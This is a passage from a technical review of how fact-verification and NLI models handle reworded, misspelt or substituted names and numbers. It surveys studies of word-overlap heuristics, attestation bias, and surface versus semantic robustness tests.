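Mistral 7B was also the most accurate prompted model in the FEVER spelling tests. With worked examples, it was equally accurate on items that fit the word-overlap heuristic and items that violate it. This makes reliance on word overlap a less likely cause of its spelling errors, although the two tests used different prompts and kinds of text.

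A limited search found no HANS scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Any such scores would need careful interpretation because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data.

More recent evidence concerns embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent texts. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. A model passed if the two sentences with the same meaning were closest together. Models trained to produce embeddings passed almost every time when the misleading sentence named a different entity, but did poorly when it changed a relation, such as by swapping subject and object. If verifiers built on similar models behave the same way, they should detect a change from Novak to Huber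 more easily than a swap of subject and object. This result is only suggestive, because the embedding models do not give verdicts.

### When the texts share few words

If a model has learned to associate entailment with shared words, it may also reject a true claim that is worded differently from the evidence. This bias matters most for aliases, misspellings and paraphrases, which reduce the number of shared words but should leave the verdict at "supported".

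Labels in NLI data correlate with word overlap. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, average overlap is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral pairs, even after filtering to reduce the differences. Predicting labels from overlap alone, with entailment for the highest values and neutral for the lowest, gave a weighted F1 of 56.95% on the unfiltered data and 39.66% on the hard version. So a model can benefit from treating low overlap as a sign of "neutral".

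Ravuru and Srivastava come closest to directly testing whether models rely on shared words. They had GPT-4o rewrite MultiNLI pairs to remove a surface pattern while keeping the label. Three of the patterns were forms of high overlap in entailed pairs, such as the two sentences sharing more than half the words of the shorter one. For all three, both BERT and RoBERTa gave entailment a significantly lower probability after the rewrite, by more than three points on average.

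The rewrites often removed several patterns at once, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. Some rewrites may also have weakened the entailment. A reviewer judged that 45 of 50 NLI rewrites clearly kept their label and that the other five were borderline. If a few rewrites did change entailment to neutral, the lower probabilities for them would be correct but would still add to the drop.

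Large language models also do worse when paraphrasing reduces overlap, but not necessarily because of this bias. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested models on metaphorical sentences and their literal paraphrases. On one dataset, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B from 95.04% to 87.57%, while the average number of character edits between premise and hypothesis rose from 12 to 35. The paraphrases were also longer, and some changed the correct label. In both examples that the researchers attribute to lower overlap, the model wrongly answered "entailment", whereas the reverse bias would push it away from that answer.

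### Clues in the claim alone

A verifier can also predict a verdict without using the evidence. FEVER's annotators wrote some false claims by negating true ones, so a word such as "not" can be a sign that a claim is false. In MultiNLI, about 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa relied on this clue.

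Schuster and colleagues (2019) documented such clues in FEVER and built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, that makes them useless. It pairs each claim with one piece of evidence that supports it and another that refutes it. A verifier that uses only the claim has to give the same verdict both times, so it can't score above 50%. The test set doesn't cover the "not enough information" verdict.

A name can also be a clue of this kind. If most training claims about one politician are false, a verifier may learn to associate the politician's name with "refuted". Joint renaming would then change the verdict even though overlap stays the same. A tester can check for this by running the verifier on the original and renamed claims without any evidence. If the verdicts differ, the name itself is acting as a clue.

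### Other explanations, and tests to separate them

Name errors may also occur because the tokeniser splits the name badly, the model remembers facts about the person or place, or the name is unfamiliar. Joint renaming, which changes the name in both the claim and the evidence, can separate these explanations from overlap because the share of matching words stays the same. The new names need to differ in only one respect at a time.

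| Explanation | Names to compare, in both claim and evidence | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Equally common names that split into few or many pieces | More errors with many pieces |
| Memorised facts | Equally familiar people, where the claim is true of only one in real life | More errors where the claim conflicts with real life |
| Unfamiliar names | Common and rare names with the same number of pieces and no known link to the claim | More errors with rare names |

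In the test of tokenisation, renaming can also change the overlap between claim and evidence. If a model matches pieces of words rather than whole words, a name that splits into more pieces counts for more. Suppose the evidence is "Novak taught Weiss" and the claim is "Novak tutored Weiss". If every word is one piece, two of the claim's three pieces match. If a name with three pieces replaces "Novak" in both sentences, four of five match. Using claims whose words all occur in the evidence avoids this problem, because their overlap is complete however the tokeniser splits the name.

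Existing evidence does not show which explanation matters most. The results on tokenisation conflict, and none come from fact verification. In question answering, Yan and colleagues found losses after renaming, which suggest that memory and familiarity both matter. In verification, memory could also produce attestation bias, where a model labels a claim as supported because the claim appeared in its training data.

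To test whether word overlap explains the errors on misspelt names, a tester can compare a claim that misspells a name with one that replaces another word with a synonym. If the evidence contains "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss", it supports both "Maria Novka taught Jana Weiss" and "Maria Novak instructed Jana Weiss", and each claim shares four of its five words with the evidence. If the verifier rejects such claims equally often, overlap is enough to explain the errors. If it rejects the misspelt ones more often, the problem is in how it handles the name. Comparing misspellings that the tokeniser splits into different numbers of pieces could then show whether the tokeniser is responsible.

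Entity substitution also allows the opposite test, restoring the missing overlap without making the claim true. The claim "Maria Huber taught Jana Weiss" has an overlap of 4/5 with the original evidence. Adding the sentence "Maria Huber lives in Linz" to the evidence raises it to 5/5, but the right verdict is still "not enough information". A verifier that now answers "supported" is probably relying on shared words. Adding a sentence of the same length about someone else instead would serve as a control, showing whether extra text alone changes the answer.

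## Do large language models judge a claim by what they remember about the names in it?

Large language models sometimes judge a claim by what they remember instead of by the evidence, and the names in the claim help trigger the memory. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found this in three large models and called it attestation bias. A model with this bias affirms that a claim follows from the evidence because its training text contained the claim, regardless of the evidence. The bias could explain why joint renaming changes some verdicts although the number of shared words stays the same.

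### How the tests separate memory from inference

To test for memory, McKenna and colleagues needed pairs in which the names don't affect the right answer, so they used an NLI dataset called Levy/Holt. The premise and hypothesis in each pair mention the same two entities but differ in the predicate, the phrase that relates them. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but not the other way round, because a company can own something without having bought it. They used only pairs where the entailment holds in one direction. The test set has 1,784 of these, and half are entailments.

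They changed the pairs in three ways, with two versions of the last.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | George Bush was the Governor of Texas | George Bush is a politician from Texas | Yes |
| Random premise | George Bush resided in Texas | George Bush is a politician from Texas | No |
| Original | India exports tons of rice | India exports rice | Yes |
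| Generic arguments | location X exports tons of food Y | location X exports food Y | Yes |
| Random arguments, rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies | Yes |
| Random arguments, frequent names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | Helsinki exports Granny Smith | Yes |

With a random premise, the claim is still familiar but no longer supported. The other changes make the claim unfamiliar while leaving its support in place. The random-argument test is a form of joint renaming that replaces names with others of the same type, drawn from either the rarest or the most frequent 5% of entities in a large news collection.

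To find out which claims a model remembered, the researchers gave it the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. This test shows which claims the model labels true, but not whether they appeared in its training text, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

### Familiar claims pass with irrelevant evidence

When claims were paired with random premises, LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" for claims it had judged true without a premise as for other claims. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5, which gave the wrong answer for 41.3% of the claims it had judged true and 18.8% of the others.

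Some of these answers were correct. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. But those premises would have to be heavily concentrated among the familiar claims to explain the whole gap.

Telling GPT-3.5 to disregard whether the statements were true hardly helped. The two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio between them stayed at 2.2.

A verifier may therefore accept a well-known true claim even when given evidence that does not support it. For example, evidence that Google owns YouTube does not show that Google bought it, but a model that has memorized the purchase may still answer "supported". A test that checks only whether the claim is true would miss this error, and a reader who checked the cited evidence would find nothing about a purchase. A false or outdated claim could pass in the same way if the training text repeated it often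 enough.

A model can reach many verdicts from memory alone. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without giving it any evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest.

### What happens when the names change

The random-premise test compares familiar claims with unfamiliar ones, which may also differ in other ways. Renaming is a stronger test because it compares each claim with a renamed copy of itself. The table shows recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model recognised.

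| Model | Original names | Type labels | Rare names | Frequent names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

With frequent names, GPT-3.5 missed almost half of the entailments, although the reasoning and the shared words had not changed. Its precision, the share of its "entailment" answers that were right, rose slightly from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half of the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that it wrongly answered "entailment" for about 56% of the other pairs with the original names and about 25% with frequent names.

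Renaming mostly made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer "entailment", whether or not that was the right answer, so its overall accuracy fell by only about three points, from 68% to 65%. Accuracy alone would have shown little of this change. PaLM's accuracy fell more, by about eight points.

Frequent names lowered recall more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about an entity a model has been trained on, the worse it becomes at drawing new inferences about that entity. But a model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki may also have more evidence against the claim that the city exports apples, and the test doesn't separate these explanations. Yan and colleagues found that unfamiliar names did more harm than familiar ones in question answering, but their models had to find a name in a passage. A tester who renames people or places should therefore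 report how well known the new names are.

The effect was weaker on RTE-1, an older NLI dataset with more varied sentences. Frequent names lowered GPT-3.5's recall there from 96.5% to 80.5%, but PaLM's only from 84.0% to 82.0% and LLaMA's from 52.5% to 51.5%. Evidence from Wikipedia is probably more like RTE-1 than like the short, regular sentences of Levy/Holt, so a verifier may lose less than the table suggests.

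Attestation bias also predicts that a verifier will return "supported" less often after the name in a famous true claim is changed, but that renaming will have little effect if the claim was already unknown, as with the invented Maria Novak. Reliance on shared words predicts no difference between famous and unknown claims. Memory could also have contributed to the errors caused by spelling changes on FEVER, since look-alike characters in "Benjamin" may have prevented the verifier from recalling Franklin's birth year as well as from matching the name to the evidence.

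### Placeholders can cause errors of their own

PaLM recognised fewer entailments with type labels than with real names of either kind. Memorisation can't explain that difference, because the sentences with new names were just as unlikely to appear in the training text as those with type labels. Phrases such as "location X" may be harder for a model to process.

Placeholders also lower accuracy on causal questions. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced meaningful variable names with placeholders, such as "X1" for "smoking", but kept the probabilities needed for the answer. On questions about the effect of an intervention, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five models with up to 14 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost only 3.2 points.

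Yu and Zhou attribute the losses to reliance on familiar words, but some of their edited questions are garbled. One gives probabilities for "people who drink coffee" and then asks about the effect of "X2 coffee". As a check, they put placeholders in questions whose variables were already invented words, and accuracy hardly changed. This check is weak because the models scored near chance on those questions or gave almost the same answer every time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

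The study is relevant to choosing a control, though it did not involve people, places or fact verification. If performance drops after placeholders replace names, the cause could be that the model can no longer use what it remembers about them, or that the wording is odd. A second test with real replacement names helps to tell which.

### A separate bias about verbs

Language models also have a bias that doesn't depend on names. A specific verb usually entails a more general one, as "sprint" entails "run", and general verbs are usually more common. A model can therefore guess the direction of an entailment by comparing how common the two predicates are. McKenna and colleagues call this the relative-frequency bias. When the premises were random and type labels replaced the names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the premise had the rarer predicate.

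Joint renaming doesn't change either predicate, so this bias by itself can't make a verdict depend on a name. But it can interfere with tests that compare a misspelt name with a synonym. Changing "taught" to "instructed" in the claim introduces a rarer verb, which could push a model away from "supported" for reasons unrelated to word overlap. The tester should choose a synonym that is about as common as the original word.

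The bias also appears in newer models. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, divided Levy/Holt pairs by whether the frequency rule gives the right answer. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 when the rule was right and 70.6 when it was wrong. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 14 points. It grew to 16 to 25 points after the researchers trained the models further on an NLI dataset, so such training can strengthen this kind of bias.

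### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

A limited search found no random-premise test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody can yet compare the ratios directly. A related test splits the Levy/Holt dataset by whether a model's memory matches the right answer. It matches when a familiar claim follows from the premise or an unfamiliar one does not. McKenna and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory matched and 10.8 when it did not, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

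The gap was no smaller in 2024. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tested a later version of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Both models scored 81 to 82 when the label matched what they remembered and about zero when it did not. Type labels raised the low scores by less than three points. The paper mainly proposes combining a model's answers over several substituted versions of a claim.

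These scores exaggerate how often memory misleads a model in ordinary use. In the pairs where memory conflicts with the label, the claim is unfamiliar whenever it is entailed and familiar whenever it isn't, so even a modest preference for familiar claims ranks the pairs in the wrong order. The 2024 test gave the models no worked examples, while the 2023 test gave four, so the larger gap doesn't show that newer models rely more on memory.

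Tests from 2026 are closer to fact verification. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models FEVER claims that the evidence supports or refutes and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy remained, so lower figures are better.

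| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Left after first deletion (%) | Left after fourth deletion (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 56 | 32 |

Remaining evidence, rather than memory, may explain why the models kept some verdicts after the first deletion. FEVER's annotators did not mark every sentence that could justify a verdict, and the models did not cite every useful sentence. The fourth deletion is therefore a better test of memory. After it, Gemini and Qwen kept almost none of their verdicts, while Llama kept about a third.

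GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER after four deletions but only 1% to 3% on three datasets about science, climate and COVID-19. This would make sense if the model relied on memory, because FEVER's claims concern popular Wikipedia pages. But the datasets also differ in how much text they contain, and four deletions may leave almost nothing of a short scientific abstract.

When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER in the usual way, it kept 89% of its accuracy after the first deletion. This is weak evidence that the model relied on memory, because they had left out claims labelled "not enough information", so it never saw the label it was supposed to switch to. After training that included copies of the claims without their evidence, it kept less than 1%, so training can largely prevent the model from keeping a verdict without evidence.

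### When the evidence contradicts a remembered fact

Deleting evidence tests whether a model can fill the gap from memory. A harder case is a knowledge conflict, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes as a disagreement between what a model has stored in its weights and what it receives as input. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* tests this on seven models. Each model first judged a claim several times without evidence and counted as confident if it always gave the same verdict. Models that were right then received evidence in which either the entities or the wider meaning had been changed, and models that were wrong received accurate evidence.

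| Model | Confident and right: kept the verdict against altered evidence (%) | Confident and wrong: corrected the verdict with accurate evidence (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | 30.8 |

None of the models corrected even half of its confident errors when given accurate evidence. A model relying only on memory should keep its right and wrong verdicts about equally often, but GPT-4o-mini gave up 60% of its right verdicts when given altered evidence and only 25% of its wrong ones when given accurate evidence. The evidence may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o wrote the altered evidence to contradict the original, while the accurate evidence came from existing fact-checking datasets and may have been less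 explicit.

In the first column of results, the study counts keeping a true verdict as a success, because its aim is to judge whether the claim is true. For an entailment-based verifier, the same result is a failure to follow the evidence. The models could answer only "support" or "refute", so they could not withhold a verdict when changed entities left the claim open.

Larger models seem to do better. The study's overall score is positive when a model corrects wrong verdicts more readily than it abandons right ones. The score was negative for the Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and positive for the one with 70 billion.

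The models also judged claims about events that happened after their training ended, which they could not have remembered. Llama 3 8B corrected 95% of its confident errors on these claims, compared with 31% on older ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 29% on the new claims and 44% on the older ones. All the new claims were true, so a model that tends to answer "support" whenever it receives evidence would also do well on them.

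The newer results show that memory still affects verdicts, but they do not show whether the effect has shrunk or grown since 2023. The differences between models are large, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### When a verifier needs its memory

A verifier that ignored everything it had learned would make other mistakes, because it could not match "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" to "Pelé", expand "NYT" or place Graz in Austria unless the evidence supplied the connection.

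The Levy/Holt tests can't show what a verifier would lose without such knowledge, because both sentences in each pair always use the same names, and McKenna and colleagues deliberately avoided datasets that require knowledge of the world. Replacing names with type labels removes the bias partly by hiding which entity is meant, and a verifier needs that information to resolve an alias.

Identifying who or what a name refers to is different from recalling whether the claim is true, and a tester can check the two separately with the same alias. Given evidence that Pelé won three World Cups, a verifier should support the claim that Edson Arantes do Nascimento did. Given evidence only that Pelé played for Santos, it should return "not enough information" for the same claim, even though the claim is true. A verifier that returns "supported" both times is probably recalling the fact.

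Sometimes a model must set aside one remembered fact and use another in the same inference. Suppose the evidence gives a famous person's birthplace as Linz, contrary to what the model remembers, and the claim says the person was born in Austria. The model has to accept the new birthplace but still remember which country Linz is in. An instruction to ignore all prior knowledge would rule out the right answer, because the evidence never mentions Austria. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies tasks with this structure in small models trained from scratch.

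## How do surface and semantic perturbations compare as tests of robustness?

Surface perturbations, such as respellings, test whether a verifier keeps its verdict when it should, while semantic perturbations, such as entity substitutions, test whether it changes its verdict when it should. The two tests catch opposite errors, so a verifier can pass one perfectly and fail the other completely. Existing results don't show that either test is harder in general, because which one is harder depends on the model and its training.

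### A worked example

Suppose a tester takes 100 claims that the evidence supports and makes two copies of each, one with a misspelt name and one with someone else's name. The right verdict is "supported" for the misspelt copies and "not enough information" for the ones that name someone else. The table shows how many verdicts three imaginary verifiers would get right.

| Verifier | Respelled claims right | Substituted claims right | Average | Discrimination |
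|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores names | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Demands exact matches | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Useful | 90 | 80 | 85 | 70 |

A tester who only respelled names would choose a verifier that ignores them, even though it would accept any person as Jana Weiss's teacher. Testing only by swapping in different names would instead favor a verifier that requires exact matches, which rejects a true claim over a single typo.

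The last column is the percentage of respelled claims labelled "supported" minus the percentage of substituted claims given that label. For the useful verifier, that is 90 − 20 = 70. If a verifier uses only two verdicts, this equals the sum of its two scores minus 100. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. A verifier that treats misspelt and wrong names alike, including one that answers at random, scores zero. The average of its two scores is 50, which looks like partial success.

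A stricter measure counts a claim only if the verifier gets every version of it right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls this contrast consistency. A contrast set is a group of items close to an original item, each with its own correct label. In the example, the useful verifier makes 30 errors, so it gets both copies right for 70 to 80 of the 100 claims. The other two verifiers never get both right.

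A tester can also build contrasting items by editing the evidence. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), which introduced the VitaminC dataset, gives the claim "Tom Hanks was honored by a president" as an example. A verifier should accept the claim when given the real evidence and reject it when given fictional evidence that contradicts it. As with FEVER-Symmetric, a verifier that ignores the evidence can't get both verdicts right.

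### Different uses of "semantic"

Researchers use the terms "surface" and "semantic" inconsistently. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) uses "semantic sensitivity" for a model's tendency to change its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, so its edits are surface perturbations. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) describes changing "3.5%" to "six percent" as a surface rewrite, but this is a semantic perturbation because it makes a true claim false.

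Some terms avoid the confusion by describing the error instead of the edit. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define two kinds of adversarial example, where f is the model's answer, O is the right answer, x is the original text and x′ is the edited text:

- fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x), but O(x′) = O(x)
- obstinate: f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x)

A verifier that gets the original right is fickle if it then rejects "Maria Novka" and obstinate if it accepts "Maria Huber". Other researchers call these errors over-sensitivity and over-stability.

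### Rewordings and negations of FEVER claims

Thorne and Vlachos, in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, used both kinds of edit on FEVER claims. They wrote 65 rules for common sentence patterns. 23 rules reword the claim and keep its verdict, such as changing "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" to "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". Another 19 negate the claim, and the remaining 23 negate and reword it, which swaps "supported" and "refuted". The rules turned 2,708 claims into 29,495 new ones, and the evidence stayed the same.

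The accuracy of complete fact-checking systems fell by 11.3 to 29.2 percentage points on a balanced selection of the new claims. The table shows the loss in points for each kind of edit. In the first two rows, the researchers supplied the evidence, so the losses come from the verdict step.

| System | Reworded | Negated | Negated and reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DecAtt, evidence supplied | 11.9 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
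| ESIM, evidence supplied | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| DecAtt with search | 8.5 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| ESIM with search | 9.0 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| UNC | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| UCL | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Athene | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Papelo | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |

Negation did more damage than rewording in every row except Athene's. Results for Athene and Papelo, two of the best systems in the 2018 FEVER competition, show that a model's bias toward one verdict can affect which test looks harder. Athene answered "supported" to most of the new claims. If the correct verdicts were roughly balanced, always answering "supported" would be right for about a third of the reworded claims and about half of the negated ones, since negated claims are never "not enough information". Athene scored 40% on reworded claims and 53% to 57% on negated ones. Papelo mostly answered "not enough information", which is sometimes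 right for a reworded claim but never for a negated one.

The larger losses from negation do not show that semantic edits are harder in general. Negating a false claim produces a true one that contains "not". A model that has learned to associate "not" with falsehood would get this claim wrong even if it compares other claims with the evidence well.

Some of the expected verdicts may also be wrong. One rule changes "X was born in Y" to "X was never born". If the evidence says that Novak was born in Graz, it refutes both the claim that she was born in Linz and the claim that she was never born, so reversing the verdict to "supported" would be a mistake. Thorne and Vlachos read 300 claims from a sample of 1,000 and accepted 270 (90%), but the faults they describe concern grammar and sense, not wrong verdicts. In 21 of the 30 rejected claims, a rule had used "it" for a person.

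### Results from only one kind of edit

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six NLI models that other researchers had trained on MultiNLI. They took pairs that a model had classified correctly and used a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to rephrase each hypothesis in five ways. They kept a rephrasing only if the NLI model itself predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two people then checked 100 of the rephrasings and judged 99% of them equivalent to the original.

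At least one of the five rephrasings changed the model's answer for 12.9% of the MultiNLI pairs. The average was 23.7% on SNLI and ANLI, an especially difficult NLI dataset. These are worst-case rates; if the five rephrasings acted independently, 12.9% would correspond to a 2.7% chance of a change per rephrasing. The ANLI results are also hard to interpret because the models got only 27% to 53% of the original pairs right, and some of those were probably lucky guesses, which would change easily.

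The paper reports that more than half of the changes were to the opposite label, but that figure includes every neutral pair whose label changed, even though neutral has no opposite. Among the MultiNLI entailments, 13.4% changed label at least once, and only 2.8% ever changed to contradiction. If rephrasing a true claim changed the verdict of a verifier with the same weakness, the change would usually be from "supported" to "not enough information".

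*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses surface edits to test six automatic metrics that score how well a source document supports a summary. The documents were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways, including paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms and restating it with a logically equivalent negation.

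The scores should have stayed about the same, but every metric's scores changed after some of the edits. BARTScore, which estimates how probable a summary is given its source, fell after nearly every edit to the legal summaries. AlignScore fell sharply on the same summaries after paraphrasing, negation and further shortening. MiniCheck hardly changed, except after negation. Some changes may have been justified, because shortening a summary removes content and another edit added a sentence from the source.

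MiniCheck's stability is a good sign, but the experiment has no summaries with new factual errors, so it can't show whether MiniCheck handles rewording correctly or is insensitive to most changes.

A test that uses only semantic edits has the opposite gap. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions and correct answers and made five versions of each answer. Version 0 paraphrases the original answer, and each later version has more errors. In an answer about the Declaration of Independence, the date moves from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and British rule eventually becomes Spanish rule. A good metric should score each version lower than the one before it.

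The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently scores fell as errors increased, with −1 meaning that they always fell. Six language models that judged whole answers had values between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split an answer into separate statements and checked each one did better, with values between −0.94 and −0.96.

These results don't prove that the better methods recognised errors, because each version also changes more words than the last. A program that counted matching words would probably rank the versions well too. The paraphrase in version 0 shows how a method handles one harmless rewrite, but there is no set of increasingly large harmless rewrites to compare with the increasingly large errors. Gharsallah and colleagues say they did not test edits that preserve the facts, and they suggest adding them as a control.

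### Numbers with a new form or a new value

Aarnes and Setty applied surface and semantic edits to the same true claims and tested the same models on both. They used QuanTemp, a dataset of real claims about numbers, with evidence for each claim and two possible verdicts, true and false. Three of their edits (switching between digits and words, adding "about", and replacing an exact number with a range) have one version that keeps the value and another that changes it. Numbers are a useful comparison for names because both can be written in several forms, and a small change in form can produce a different number or name.

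The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over these three edits. Rows not labeled with a model name refer to Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after different training. Discrimination is again the sum of the scores on both kinds of edit, minus 100.

| Model | Original true claims | Same value | New value | Discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 71.0 |
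| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, no further training | 86.4 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 63.4 |
| Trained on unedited claims | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Trained on unedited and edited claims | 93.2 | 91.2 | 95.9 | 87.1 |

The model trained on unedited claims behaves almost exactly like the hypothetical verifier that ignores names. It accepted 95.8% of the claims with the right value and 91.5% of those with a wrong value. A test that only changed the form of the numbers would have ranked it first. Its accuracy stayed below 13% on all six kinds of edit that made a true claim false, including three that have no version that leaves the claim true. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary training led the model to confirm the claim's wording without checking the number against the evidence.

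GPT-5.4 Pro scored 90.7% when an edit changed a number's value and 80.3% when it changed only the number's form. But the model tends to answer "false", since it got 95.3% of the unedited false claims right and only 78.1% of the unedited true ones. Changing only the form of a number did not lower its accuracy. Comparing the scores after editing without these starting points would wrongly suggest that surface edits did more damage.

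Training on a mixture of original and edited claims raised accuracy to between 96% and 100% on every kind of edit that changed the correct verdict. The gain was largest when the new number was close to the old one, at 7.5 points for differences of up to 10% compared with 2.9 points for differences of more than 100%. This suggests that the model had learned to compare values and was not just recognising edited text. However, the training lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on unedited true claims and by 4.6 points on claims that expressed the same value in a new form.

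Training only on harmful edits can produce the opposite failure, making a verifier more like one that demands exact matches. When Aarnes and Setty trained the model on unedited claims and claims with random numbers, it detected 97.7% of the random replacements. But it accepted only 58.3% of the true claims with "about" before the number, and 18.4% of those that gave a correct range.

The repair also did not carry over to changes in the evidence. On numerical examples from VitaminC, the model trained on edited QuanTemp claims got both verdicts right for only 54.5% of the claims that came with two versions of the evidence, compared with 84.3% for the model without further training. In one typical error, the repaired model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Training on both datasets raised the score to 97.2%.

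The study's exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran each model once and excluded answers in the wrong format, which were common for the untrained Qwen model. Their 74.0% average for GPT-5.4 Pro on all edits they counted as making a claim false includes a score of 17.0% when number signs replaced the digits. A claim with a hidden number is not really false, and a three-way verifier could answer "not enough information". Unlike names, numbers have an order and a distance from one another, so the results can't predict how a verifier would treat surnames.

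### Is either test harder?

Antonyms fooled NLI models more often than synonyms did in experiments by Chen, Ji and Evans. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then searched for replacement words that would make each model answer wrongly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower figures mean a more robust model. A synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes, and an antonym attack succeeds if it stays the same.

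| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| Extra training with synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Extra training with both | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

The antonym attacks succeeded more often than the synonym attacks, even though they could change only one word and the synonym attacks could change any number. This may not mean that semantic edits are harder for the model, because the researchers assumed that each antonym changed the right answer, which they acknowledge is sometimes false. For example, if "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", it still entails "we should have some outdoor activities". A search for antonyms that leave the model's answer unchanged will tend to find such cases, and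 the test will count these correct answers as errors.

The effect of training is clearer, because the same attacks were run before and after it. Training with synonyms made both models less fickle and more obstinate. Chen, Ji and Evans attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. The training teaches a model to keep its answer for any text within a certain distance of the original, but a text with a different meaning can be closer than one with the same meaning. In extreme cases, names that differ by one letter, such as Sandburg and Sandberg, can refer to different people, while Pelé and his full name look very different but refer to the same person.

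Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared factual corrections with harmless edits on the same summaries. They took summaries with known errors and minimally corrected versions of them, and had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without correcting the errors. A good metric should score a corrected summary higher than the original and a reworded one about the same.

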